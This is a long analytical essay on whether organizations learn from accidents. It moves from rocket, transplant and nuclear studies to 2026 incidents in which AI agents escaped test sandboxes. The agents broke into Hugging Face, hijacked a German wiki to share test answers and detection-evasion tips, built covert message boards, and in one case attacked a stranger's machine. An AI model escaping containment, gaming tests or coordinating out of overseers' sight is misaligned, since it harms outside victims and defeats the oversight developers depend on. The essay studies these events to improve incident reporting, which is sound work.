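To see why, suppose that a rocket has the same small chance of failure on every flight, and that we group its flights by how many failures came before them. Each group, except perhaps the last, is a run of successes that ends in a single failure, because that failure starts the next group. The failure therefore always comes when the group's total of past successes is at its highest. This makes past successes appear to raise the chance of failure in the calculation and, to compensate, past failures appear to lower it. In one random series of 1,000 attempts with six failures, each past failure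 seemed to cut the chance of another by 3 percentage points, although the true chance was only 1%. The usual test for statistical significance should give a false positive in 5% of random series, but Bennett and Snyder got one in closer to half.

They then analyzed more than 111,000 liver transplants performed in the United States between 1989 and 2011, counting an operation as a failure if the patient died within a day. The usual method showed strong learning from failure, but the effect was only about half as large as the one it finds in random data. A better method, which looks only at the last few operations, found no direct evidence of learning. If anything, a patient's risk of dying, normally just over 1%, was about 0.7 percentage points higher when the previous patient had died.

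However, this method could easily miss slow learning. Transplants at a center were about nine days apart on average, so the ten previous operations cover only about three months. If a hospital investigated a death, argued about the findings and changed its procedure half a year later, the method would not detect the effect of that change.

Bennett and Snyder say that they have not refuted the earlier studies, but their criticism does more damage to some than to others. Madsen and Desai's study of launches is the most exposed, because it used both running totals and found roughly what random data would produce. Bennett and Snyder also list the railroad and airline studies. The airline study seems safer, since it counted only events from the last three years, which is close to the remedy they recommend, and its main finding concerns the variety of causes. (The flaw can't explain the result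 for heart surgeons, because it pushes the other way.)

### The dispute between the two theories

The statistical studies suggest that some learning happens, but they are compatible with both Perrow's theory and that of the high reliability researchers. Perrow can accept that airlines have become safer and still expect an accident that nobody foresaw. High reliability researchers can say that an industry that learns badly lacks the right organization.

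Todd La Porte, one of the founders of high reliability research, complained in 1994 that Sagan had attacked a straw man. He said his group had described how a few organizations avoided disaster and had not promised that others could do the same. The group's work also offers an answer to Sagan's argument about learning. *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, a history of the field by Roberts, another founder, explains that these organizations avoid learning their main task by trial and error. Poor learning from accidents is therefore less of a problem for them, as long as they learn from smaller things.

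The answer is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak. The original project studied parts of three organizations that seemed to perform well: US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. Roberts admits that most research in the field still selects its cases by their results. Researchers who study only safe organizations can't tell which practices make them safe, because unsafe organizations may have the same ones. She retells an old army story about a gun crew in which one man always stood to the side with his fist held out. Nobody knew why until a veteran of the First World War explained that the position dated from when horses pulled the guns and someone had to hold them.

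Roberts also notes that the researchers studied how the organizations worked at the time and knew little of their history, so they could not observe the learning that had made the organizations safe. A safe unit can also belong to an organization that is unsafe elsewhere. The company that ran Diablo Canyon also owned the gas pipeline that exploded in San Bruno in 2010.

In 2009, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues complained in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that there seemed to be no systematic way to settle the debate between Perrow and his opponents. A plane crash might support Perrow, while the long decline in crashes might support his opponents, and both sides could cite Sagan's near misses.

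Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable has no time limit, so no accident-free period can disprove it. He also admitted that he might have judged how tightly coupled some systems were partly from how often they had accidents, which would make his theory circular. High reliability theory also becomes impossible to refute if researchers stop calling an organization highly reliable once it has a disaster. Dulac and colleagues quote an old definition under which an organization qualified as highly reliable if it had avoided catastrophe on tens of thousands of occasions when it could have failed. They object that almost any hazardous activity could fail at any second, so an organization might have accidents every day and still qualify.

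More limited versions of both theories can be proved wrong. If complex and tightly coupled systems are more dangerous, they should have more accidents than other systems with similar hazards. In *Limits of safety*, Sagan predicted that countries with new nuclear forces would run an even greater risk of accidents than the United States had. This is a fair test in principle, but those countries are unlikely to publish the results.

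Leveson and colleagues argue that Perrow's theory fails such a test. He classed aircraft and nuclear weapons as complex and tightly coupled, but airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. Mining and many kinds of manufacturing, which should be safer by his scheme, have had worse records. Airliners are a good counterexample, but nuclear weapons are a poor one, because even 60 years without an accidental detonation are compatible with a risk of about 5% a year by the formula used earlier for the Space Shuttle.

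### Designs instead of industries

Leveson and colleagues argue that both Perrow and the high reliability researchers use the wrong unit of analysis. Both ask whether an industry is complex and tightly coupled, but this depends on how engineers design a particular system. The designers of air traffic control, for example, divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft far enough apart that a controller usually has time to correct a mistake, even though the system looks tightly coupled because planes move fast and collisions kill people. High reliability researchers had used air traffic control as a counterexample to Perrow, but its good record is not evidence against him if it is loosely coupled.

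Perrow distrusted backup devices, but he was wrong to treat them as the only remedy. Designers can also make a system safer by replacing a dangerous chemical with a harmless one, or by shaping two plugs so that nobody can connect the wrong wires. Perrow was right that an extra safety device can cause an accident. In 1966, a piece of metal that engineers had added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan as a safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

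High reliability researchers make a related mistake when they equate reliability with safety. A component is reliable if it meets its specification. In 1999 the Mars Polar Lander probably crashed even though all its parts were reliable in this sense. Its legs produced a brief false signal when they unfolded, which was normal. The software took the signal for a landing, as its specification required, and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air.

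A reporting system that records only failed parts would miss an event in which no part failed, even if staff reported honestly. To catch the danger, staff would have to report surprises, such as an unexpected signal, even if everything seemed to work.

Leveson and colleagues also doubt that other organizations can copy the practices of aircraft carriers. La Porte and Consolini had been impressed that even the lowest-ranking sailor could stop a landing. This works because stopping a landing on a carrier in open sea is almost always safe. At a busy airport, a pilot who breaks off a landing may fly into the path of a plane taking off from another runway. The researchers also observed carriers in peacetime, when they could cancel flights in bad weather with little consequence, and the crews knew their technology extremely well. NASA never knew the Shuttle that well. More than 4,000 of its components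 could cause its loss if they failed, or if both they and their backup failed. Over 3,000 of these flew with waivers because engineers had not fully resolved possible problems.

I don't expect this critique to end the dispute, and it does not prove that design matters more than organization. A proper test would require measuring how tightly coupled many individual designs are, without looking at their accident records, and then comparing their accident rates. Still, the critique makes both theories easier to test, and it gives a company an option after an accident besides accepting that another will happen or trying to operate more like an aircraft carrier. Cooke (2003), in *Learning from Incidents*, also proposed a system for learning from incidents as a bridge between the two theories.

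### Where researchers find learning

The industries in which researchers have found learning have many events, at least industry-wide, and somebody records the outcomes. An outside body usually investigates serious failures, and other companies can read at least some of its findings. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates airline accidents, and a federal agency inspects coal mines and collects their accident data. Rocket launches are less frequent, but their failures are "hard to conceal," according to the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010).

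Each of these conditions weakens one of Sagan's premises. More events make the feedback less ambiguous, and records of outcomes limit what people can hide with a faulty report. An independent investigator has less reason to favor a convenient answer, and publication overcomes secrecy between firms.

Frequent accidents alone do not ensure that an organization learns. Minor accidents were much more common in coal mines than fatal ones, but they had only a small and brief effect on the risk of a fatal accident. Minor accidents may have different causes from fatal ones, or managers may pay attention only when someone dies. Madsen thinks that companies should try to learn more from minor accidents and that investigators should spend less effort on punishing people.

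Nobody has shown how much each condition contributes, because the industries in these studies tend to have most of them at once. The conditions also make the research possible, because statisticians need many events and reliable records to detect learning. Their studies therefore leave out industries that lack these, whether or not those industries learn. The American nuclear forces that Sagan studied had few serious events, kept their records secret and had no independent investigator. They may have learned more than he thought, but the studies of airlines and mines provide little evidence that they did.

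## How AI developers handled their agent incidents in 2026

In 2026 several AI companies learned that their agents had broken into other organizations' systems or taken over websites. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools such as a browser or a command line to carry out a task. Most of these incidents began in tests or training runs that should not have affected anyone outside the company.

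AI developers met some of the conditions under which researchers have found that organizations in other industries learn from accidents. They ran huge numbers of agents and recorded nearly everything the agents did. But they had no settled practice of publishing failures, and no outside investigator could demand their records as the National Transportation Safety Board can after a crash.

OpenAI's technical report gives the dates for the largest incident, the breach of Hugging Face. Reuters and a group of independent researchers uncovered the takeover of a German wiki, and Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco* summarizes that incident and OpenAI's replies. The Anadolu Agency covered Anthropic's first three cases in July, and ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* describes a fourth. In September the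 Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government sites.

| Case | When it happened | When staff knew | When those affected heard from the company | When the public heard | Lag from the first event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach (OpenAI) | July 11–13 | Warning signs from about May 26, link to the breach on July 20 | July 20 | July 21 | 10 days to the public |
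| German wiki (OpenAI) | From mid-May | June or August, depending on the account | — | September 4 | About 112 days to the public |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | June 18 | — | September 10 | Late September | 84 days to the government |
| First three evaluation breaches (Anthropic) | From April | By July 30 | — | July 30 | 3 to 4 months to the public |
| Fourth evaluation breach (Anthropic) | January | August | By early September | Early September | 7 to 8 months to the public |

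(A dash marks a date that none of these sources gives.)

A long delay in disclosure can mean that a company hid an incident or that it didn't notice it. OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents with the Hugging Face breach and one more day to tell the public. Anthropic took about seven months to notice its fourth case, then published it within weeks. Secrecy can explain only the delay after a company knows about an incident, and the wiki case is the only one in the table where that delay was clearly long.

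### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July OpenAI tested how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It ran the tests in a sandbox, an environment closed off from the internet, and turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents found weaknesses in a shared service that supplied them with software and reached the internet through it. Looking for answers to the test, they then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other companies and researchers. Redwood Research, one of two nonprofits that OpenAI asked to review the agents' behavior, counted about 1,200 agents on an unsanctioned message board, 700 of which joined the attack.

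People at OpenAI had seen warning signs. Around May 26, an internal team noticed an agent using a message board that agents had improvised inside the shared service. The team also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. Responders traced a June 27 security alert to a test in which agents were using the service as a message board, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On July 4, the agents' activity overloaded the service and took it down. Responders then discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it.

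OpenAI rebuilt the service, fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed the tests on July 7. Agents were back on the internet on July 8, and the break-in at Hugging Face began on July 11, 46 days after the first warning.

The record supports structural secrecy as the main barrier. According to OpenAI's report, the leaders in charge of incident response did not realize on July 5 and 6 that the message board existed or that the agents' communication mattered, although responders had identified the board on June 27. Nothing in the report suggests that a rule stopped the responders from passing this on, as compartmentalization would require, or that anyone feared punishment. OpenAI also had a written procedure, since its *Frontier Governance Framework* has sections on detecting, triaging and reporting critical safety incidents.

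OpenAI could plausibly have misread these events in good faith. Nobody there had dealt with a group of agents acting together, so each event looked like an ordinary security fault in one piece of software. OpenAI also runs millions of agent sessions and presumably gets many alerts that lead nowhere, so the May and June warnings were harder to recognize at the time than they seem now. This explanation is weaker for July 5, when the responders knew that agents had taken over an internal service and crashed it, which can't have been a routine alert.

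The repair was single-loop learning in Argyris's sense. OpenAI closed the paths the agents had used, but it did not ask why they had been looking for a way out. The answer seems to be that many of their tasks were impossible. The test had 898 tasks, and in OpenAI's later analysis no model had ever solved 198 of them. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

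$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47.$$

The test's creators had already warned that some of its tasks might be impossible. OpenAI could have removed the suspect tasks in June without understanding how agents communicate.

OpenAI did tell one outside company about its July problem immediately, reporting the weakness in the shared service on July 6 to JFrog, which makes the software. Software companies have long had an accepted way to report such flaws to each other privately, so the responders knew whom to contact and what to send. They had no such way to report that agents had organized themselves, just as United had no accepted way to warn other airlines about the approach to Dulles.

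Hugging Face's openness also helped OpenAI find out what its agents had done. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an unknown attacker had broken in. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 20, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that their agents had stored and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI realized that it was responsible when it learned that Hugging Face had already canceled the credentials.

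### Why OpenAI did not disclose the wiki

DseWiki is a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the site had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. From mid-May 2026, OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits (other counts give 17,000 or 18,000 posts). They used the pages to share test answers and advice on avoiding detection. When a moderator began to delete the pages in June, agents set up backup pages.

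Accounts differ on when OpenAI learned of the agents' activity. The Indian Express' *OpenAI agents hacked a German wiki, posted 18,000 times* reports that the researchers found visits to the wiki in June from addresses linked to OpenAI, after which the posts fell sharply. The researchers concluded that OpenAI had discovered the agents and stopped them. Reuters reported on September 4 only that officials had known for weeks. Both accounts could be true if the people who shut down the activity in June did not tell the company's leaders until later. In that case, part of the delay was again due to structural secrecy. If OpenAI as a company knew by the end of June, it kept quiet for at least 66 days.

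OpenAI confirmed the episode the day after Reuters reported it. The company said in a statement, printed in full in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, that it had considered the wiki "an instance of misalignment similar to the ones we'd shared." Misalignment here means an AI system doing something its developers did not intend. OpenAI said it had usually treated misalignment as a research question and described it in publications about its models, but had handled the Hugging Face case as a security incident, for which it already had a procedure.

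This explanation is believable. OpenAI had published early signs of agents using the internet in unintended ways, and the damage to a nearly abandoned website was small. But it means that who heard about the event depended on how it was classified, even though the people who ran the wiki had to clean up either way. The victim and the public heard about security incidents within a day, while a misalignment incident could wait for the next research publication.

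An incident's similarity to an earlier one is also a poor reason not to disclose it. If agents improvise a message board once, the cause may be peculiar to that test, but if it happens again on a different system, developers elsewhere should expect it from their own agents. NASA came to accept O-ring damage on the shuttle because each case resembled the last.

OpenAI also said it left the wiki out of its technical report because the wiki had nothing to do with the breach. However, the report describes an episode on May 26 in which agents used Hugging Face accounts for an unrelated task. It also has a chapter on attacks against OpenAI's own systems that, according to the report, did not contribute to the breach. OpenAI included that chapter partly to make the account more complete. If OpenAI knew about the wiki by August 26, when the report came out, completeness would have been a good reason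 to include it too.

Reuters also reported that some employees wanted to investigate the wiki more closely but met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI called the claim about its lawyers false, according to Engadget's *Rogue OpenAI agents took over a German coding forum*. If Reuters is right, the company behaved like the firms whose lawyers advise them not to keep incident logs. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) promises to protect employees from retaliation when they raise concerns in good faith. Such a policy makes reporting less risky for employees but not for the company, which in August was already dealing with one embarrassing incident.

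Of the barriers to learning, secrecy between firms has the most support in the record, because other developers running the same risk did not hear about the wiki until September. The record does not show the motive for the silence. Either fear of more bad publicity or an honest belief that the episode was minor would explain it.

### Who wrote the history

OpenAI's report on Hugging Face does not look like a cover-up, because it describes the missed warnings of May and June and the decision to let the test continue, all of which embarrass OpenAI. The company also added dated updates to its first public statement instead of quietly changing the text.

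Nobody outside OpenAI could check most of the decisions its people had made beforehand, which were the most important part. OpenAI brought in Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, but restricted them to July 7–13. The wiki, the warnings of May and June, and the rebuilding of the service on July 5 and 6 all fell outside that week, so the two groups could examine mainly what the agents did. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI also removed some figures to protect its intellectual property.

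Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, quotes critics of this arrangement. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, compared it to a plane crash investigation in which someone has already destroyed the wreckage and the investigators get a few days to read thousands of pages. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, pointed out that groups like METR depend on OpenAI's goodwill for future access. This does not mean the reviewers softened their findings. Their 91 pages are more than twice as long as OpenAI's own report, and Redwood's count of 700 attacking agents is unflattering to OpenAI. But OpenAI did not let them examine its staff's decisions in June, which would make any finding that those decisions were sound less convincing.

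False histories can also arise when nobody has a motive to distort the record. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public AI incident monitor with machine-written summaries. One entry, *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026), dates the episode to spring 2024, and another, *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026), to May 2023. A researcher who relied on either would conclude that OpenAI had hidden the episode for more than two years, and would probably look for the cause in the wrong generation of models.

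### What Anthropic's search missed

Anthropic's fourth case happened in January, before the others in the table. During a hacking exercise, its model Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off the machine it was supposed to attack, which made the task impossible. The model tried to abort, but an error in the test setup prevented it. It then left the test environment, got into someone else's machine, and carried on until it had used up its budget for the run.

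Nobody at Anthropic noticed for about seven months. In the summer the company searched 141,000 transcripts of its evaluations for incidents of this kind and found three. It relied on AI agents for the search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly. At ten minutes per transcript, one person would need about 12 working years to read them all. The agents overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that had also had internet access. Anthropic found these in August while assembling files to share with METR.

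None of the five barriers explains this very well. Learning failed at the first step, because nobody had read the transcript. The oversight was probably innocent, since Anthropic published the fourth case itself and explained how it had missed it. It is unclear how many other incidents there are. The search found three of the four now known, but a sample of four is compatible with a detection rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%.

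Anthropic's staff went through the records a second time to prepare the files for outsiders. An outside review can therefore turn up incidents before the reviewers start reading. The case also shows a risk of publishing quickly, because the July disclosure was incomplete and readers who saw its count of three had no reason to think the search had skipped anything.

The 84-day gap in the Medicare case is harder to interpret. OpenAI may have known in June that its agents had probed a government health insurance portal and waited until September to tell the government, or it may have found out only in late summer. A spokesperson told ITPro that the Hugging Face breach had led OpenAI to review its agents' past activity, starting with the most serious effects on third parties. Such a review would likely uncover old incidents, which would then be reported long after they happened. Without knowing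 when staff first learned of the probing, we can't treat the case as evidence for any one barrier to learning.

Meta and Google also had cases in tests at Irregular, a firm that evaluates AI models for their developers. An evaluator can see problems across its customers, much as Babcock and Wilcox could with its customers' relief valves. A developer that sees one escape may blame its model, but an evaluator that has seen escapes by two developers' models has reason to suspect the test setup. The evaluator may still have a legitimate reason to keep quiet, because developers would stop hiring a firm that talked about their unreleased models. Secrecy between firms is therefore the barrier to look for here, though an evaluator could warn every customer that a certain setup lets models escape without saying whose model did.

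### Whether one failure could have warned the next

In January one of Anthropic's models could neither finish its task nor quit, and it attacked a stranger's machine. In July OpenAI's agents, many of them stuck on impossible tasks, attacked Hugging Face. The lesson from both cases is that developers should check that the task can be done, let the model give up, and make sure that nothing it can reach leads to the internet. Sharing this lesson would not have revealed any trade secrets.

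If Anthropic had read the January transcript in February and published it, OpenAI would have had about three months, enough time to look for impossible tasks, before its agents posted their first message in May. But Anthropic didn't know what was in the transcript, so secrecy between the firms was not the obstacle.

OpenAI also probably would not have acted on a competitor's warning, since it let the tests continue despite three warnings from its own systems between May and July. The same doubt applied to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Davis-Besse memo. An outside warning might still have helped, because an engineer who had read about Anthropic's case would have had a name for what he saw in June and something to show his manager.

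OpenAI may have missed a better chance to learn inside the company. According to Fortune (2026), researchers think the agents on the wiki were a different group from those that attacked Hugging Face. If staff did shut down the wiki activity in June, somebody at OpenAI knew by then that agents would build a message board out of whatever they could write to. The leaders who dealt with the July 5 outage needed that information. This argument depends on the researchers' reading of the June visits, which OpenAI has not confirmed.

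Other developers paid attention once an incident was public. Anthropic published its first three cases nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, and the timing suggests that the disclosure prompted it to do so. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, discussed both of OpenAI's incidents in his newsletter. In *Import AI 472* (2026) he wrote that more capable agents will probably be more likely to create their own ways of communicating, and that this was among the things that worried him most. Besides commenting on a rival's incidents, Anthropic had gone through its own files.

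### How long disclosure takes

Manifold Security, a company that sells protection against misbehaving agents, has listed 59 publicly reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the median time from an agent's first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days. Companies fully explained the root cause in 24% of the incidents and named the exact model and version in 12%.

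These figures come from Manifold, a vendor that benefits if customers think developers are slow and secretive. The 70-day median is counted from the agent's first action, so it combines the time a company took to notice the incident with the time it then kept quiet. A company that searches its old logs thoroughly and publishes what it finds will raise the median.

The list is also biased in the other direction, because it includes only disclosed incidents. If 60 more have happened and will never become public, then most incidents have no disclosure date, and the true median time to disclosure is infinite.

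Nobody knows how many such incidents there are, but outsiders keep finding possible cases. In early September, Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) described volunteers who had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. Most of the finds consisted of a few posts, and many had no independent confirmation or known owner. At that point OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki. Later that month it published six more cases of misalignment, the earliest from October 2025, and a framework for reporting them. Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* notes that OpenAI had acknowledged some incidents, such as an intrusion into the software repository RubyGems, only after others reported them.

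The missing details may harm other developers more than the delay does. A developer who reads that "an agent" escaped from "a test" can't tell whether its own tests have the same fault. It needs the root cause, which three out of four disclosures don't fully give. The model's version matters more to customers who run the model than to competitors, who don't.

### The case for comparing AI with hazardous industries

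Two papers from 2026 argue that AI developers should expect the same organizational failures as older industries. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compares AI companies with the organizations behind Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 2018 and 2019 Boeing 737 MAX crashes. It argues that they have four things in common: pressure to deliver, reassurance from past success, structural secrecy, and oversight that loses its independence.

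Barkett and colleagues use the 737 MAX as their example of the last. Boeing had added software that pushed the plane's nose down when a single faulty sensor gave false readings. Boeing employees had done much of the safety certification on behalf of the FAA, and FAA managers overruled FAA engineers who raised concerns. The researchers think AI companies are in a similar position, because these companies write, apply and enforce the safety policies that are supposed to restrain them.

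The Hugging Face record fits parts of this account quite well. Barkett and colleagues base their case for structural secrecy inside AI companies largely on safety researchers who left and said publicly that products had come first. OpenAI's report is better evidence because it shows specific information that one group had on June 27 and another lacked on July 5. The terms of the METR and Redwood review fit the concern about oversight. Pressure to deliver is harder to show. OpenAI resumed its tests one day after the rebuilt service came online, but it may have believed it had fixed the problem.

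Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their three cases, chosen because investigators had documented them so thoroughly, all ended in disaster and so cannot show how often the same conditions end well. They also concede that AI companies' behavior so far is consistent with both normalization of deviance and learning under difficult conditions. To distinguish the two, they propose examining when companies revise their safety policies. Revisions that follow new safety information suggest learning, while those that follow competitors' launches suggest drift. Nobody seems to have carried out this test yet.

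In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) object to the idea that AI is too new for existing safety science to apply. They argue that safety is a property of the whole system of people, incentives and machines, so a model can do well on every benchmark and still be part of an unsafe system. One of their examples is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that killed and injured patients in the 1980s while operators and regulators, overconfident in its design, discounted reports of problems.

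The Hugging Face breach partly fits Leveson's view that accidents can happen when every component works. The sandbox blocked direct internet access and the software service fetched packages from outside, both as OpenAI intended. The danger came from combining them and adding agents with impossible tasks. But the service also had flaws that its maker had to repair, so the breach was partly a component failure.

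Kroll and colleagues go too far when they reject questions about risk "from AI" itself. In the Hugging Face case, the organization's faults and the model's tendencies both mattered. Any company might have left a shared password in a test environment, but until recently nothing running there would have looked for it.

### Where the comparison breaks down

AI developers can examine an incident far more closely than any earlier industry could. Plane crash investigators have a voice recording and some flight data, while OpenAI has a record of the agents' actions, their messages, and much of the reasoning they wrote out before each action. Its investigators therefore have to guess less about what the agents were thinking.

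A developer can also repeat the event under different conditions, whereas NASA could not launch Challenger again with a warmer O-ring. After the breach, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks systems it should leave alone, and ran it with different instructions. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell more than a hundredfold when the model had the instructions and surrounding software that customers get. By the formula used earlier for the Shuttle's record, 300 repetitions without an attack would put the rate below about 1%, and a developer might run that many in an afternoon.

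Repetition solves the shortage of cases only for the situation being repeated. Three hundred runs of one task reveal little about another. Reruns also have a built-in hindsight bias. OpenAI reported that its present monitoring system would have caught the agents and paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI expanded that system after the breach, knowing what to look for. The claim has the same weakness as the simulator test after the crash of Air Florida Flight 90. A fairer test would use an incident that the monitor's designers had never seen.

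The advantage of full logs may not last, either. Nolan reports that OpenAI found the written reasoning of its newest model, Astra, reveals substantially less about possible misbehavior than that of earlier models. The logs also help only people who have access to them. The researchers who discovered the wiki had the agents' posts but not their reasoning, which they thought would have provided much more evidence about the agents' motives.

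Some differences make AI more dangerous. If a reactor operator has a bad habit, the operator on the next shift may not have it, but every copy of a model has the same tendencies. Suppose that each of 1,200 agents has only a 0.1% chance of starting a message board during its run. The chance that at least one does so is

$$1 - 0.999^{1200} \approx 70\%,$$

and the others can then find the board and join it. Independent errors would have stayed at one or two agents out of 1,200. On Redwood's count, more than half of those on the message board took part in the attack.

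Copies of a model are identical, so a developer can correct them all at once, which is quicker than retraining thousands of human operators. All 737 MAX planes also carried the same software, so two crashes were a reason to distrust the whole fleet.

Training can also reinforce the behavior behind an incident before the company has learned from it. OpenAI had trained its internal research model during the weeks when the first message board existed and agents could reach the internet by accident. Training rewards a model for completing a task and makes whatever it did to complete it more likely. OpenAI's later review found that unauthorized communication became more serious as one of the training runs went on, and that the training had rewarded some kinds of cheating. In AI training, each week in which a warning goes unheeded may make the next incident more likely, so slow reporting is more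 harmful than it was at NASA, where failing to report an O-ring leak did not make the O-rings more prone to leaking.

Lessons about a model, however, may become less useful once it is retired. On July 25 OpenAI stopped all work with the research model that had led the attack, so anything its staff had learned about that model's behavior lost most of its value. Anthropic identified its January case in August, after releasing newer models. If developers replace their models every few months and the median incident takes 70 days to become public, much of each model's time in use will have passed before outsiders learn what went wrong with it.

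Most of the lessons of 2026 applied to more than one model. Anthropic judged the behavior in its fourth case to be the same kind as in the others, which involved different models. The impossible tasks in OpenAI's test would have pushed any persistent agent toward misbehavior. A developer that records only which model misbehaved can treat the incident as resolved when it retires that model, even though its next model will take the same test with the same 198 tasks.

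## Reporting and sharing arrangements for AI developers

Any developer that runs OpenAI's hacking test will encounter the same impossible tasks, so a developer that discovers such a fault could help the others by warning them. It can report the incident to a government, tell its competitors, or publish what happened. The new laws deal almost entirely with reports to governments, and state officials said California's law did not even cover the Hugging Face breach.

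### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning those that have trained or begun to train a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. They must report every "critical safety incident". According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), this means any of four things:

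1. Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without authorization, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

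A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

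The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The report to Cal OES must give the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The report does not have to give the cause, which other developers would most want to know.

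Other developers would not see the report. Cal OES and the attorney general may pass it to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but the public cannot obtain it under California's records law. From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must also give the legislature and governor an annual report of anonymized, aggregated information. The law does not require anyone to warn other developers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had the same kind of information before the Three Mile Island accident and did not pass it on, so reporting to the government doesn't by itself overcome secrecy between firms.

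SB 53 makes it harder to rewrite the history of an incident. The law bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. These summaries might include a near miss if the developer thought it relevant.

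The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. A smaller frontier developer has the same duty to report incidents, but the law sets no penalty for failing to do so.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so as of December 2026 nobody has to report under it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act covers the same four kinds of incident as California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to file an ordinary report.

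The two states' reporting periods also begin at different points. California's begins when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that delays reaching a conclusion can say it hasn't discovered one. Under the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), the official text of the reporting section, the 72 hours can begin once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. This still leaves open whose knowledge counts, and a court might have to decide whether an on-call engineer's knowledge counts as the company's. At OpenAI, for example, responders knew about the agents' message board before the company's leaders did.

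A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports. It may share them with other government bodies, but the public cannot obtain them. The office's annual reports, which begin in 2028, can include any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer faces penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

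The office can also consider new reporting or publication requirements, including for information that emerges after an incident. It could therefore ask developers what caused an incident and publish some of their answers without a new law.

### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for high-risk systems, which are those used for sensitive purposes such as screening job applicants or running critical infrastructure. Under Article 73, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to the national authority that supervises the market. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists what counts as a serious incident: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious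 harm to property or the environment. Providers have 2 days to report a disruption of infrastructure, 10 days to report a death, and 15 days to report any other serious incident.

In 2026 the EU postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026), so Article 73 applies to little for now.

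The rules for general-purpose models matter more to the companies in the 2026 incidents. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required developers of the most capable models, classed as having "systemic risk", to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which most large American developers signed but Meta refused to sign, adds deadlines, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights.

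### An intrusion that harms nobody

Suppose a developer is testing how well an unreleased frontier model can hack. The model finds a flaw in the software around the test, reaches the internet, and gets into an accounting firm's server with a password somebody left online. It copies a few files, finds that they don't help with the test, and leaves. Nobody is hurt and the server keeps running.

Under SB 53, this is not an incident of the first three kinds, because nobody died or was injured and the damage is far below $1 billion. LawAI, a legal research institute, also ruled out those three kinds for the Hugging Face breach, and thought it far from clear that the breach qualified as the fourth and last kind.

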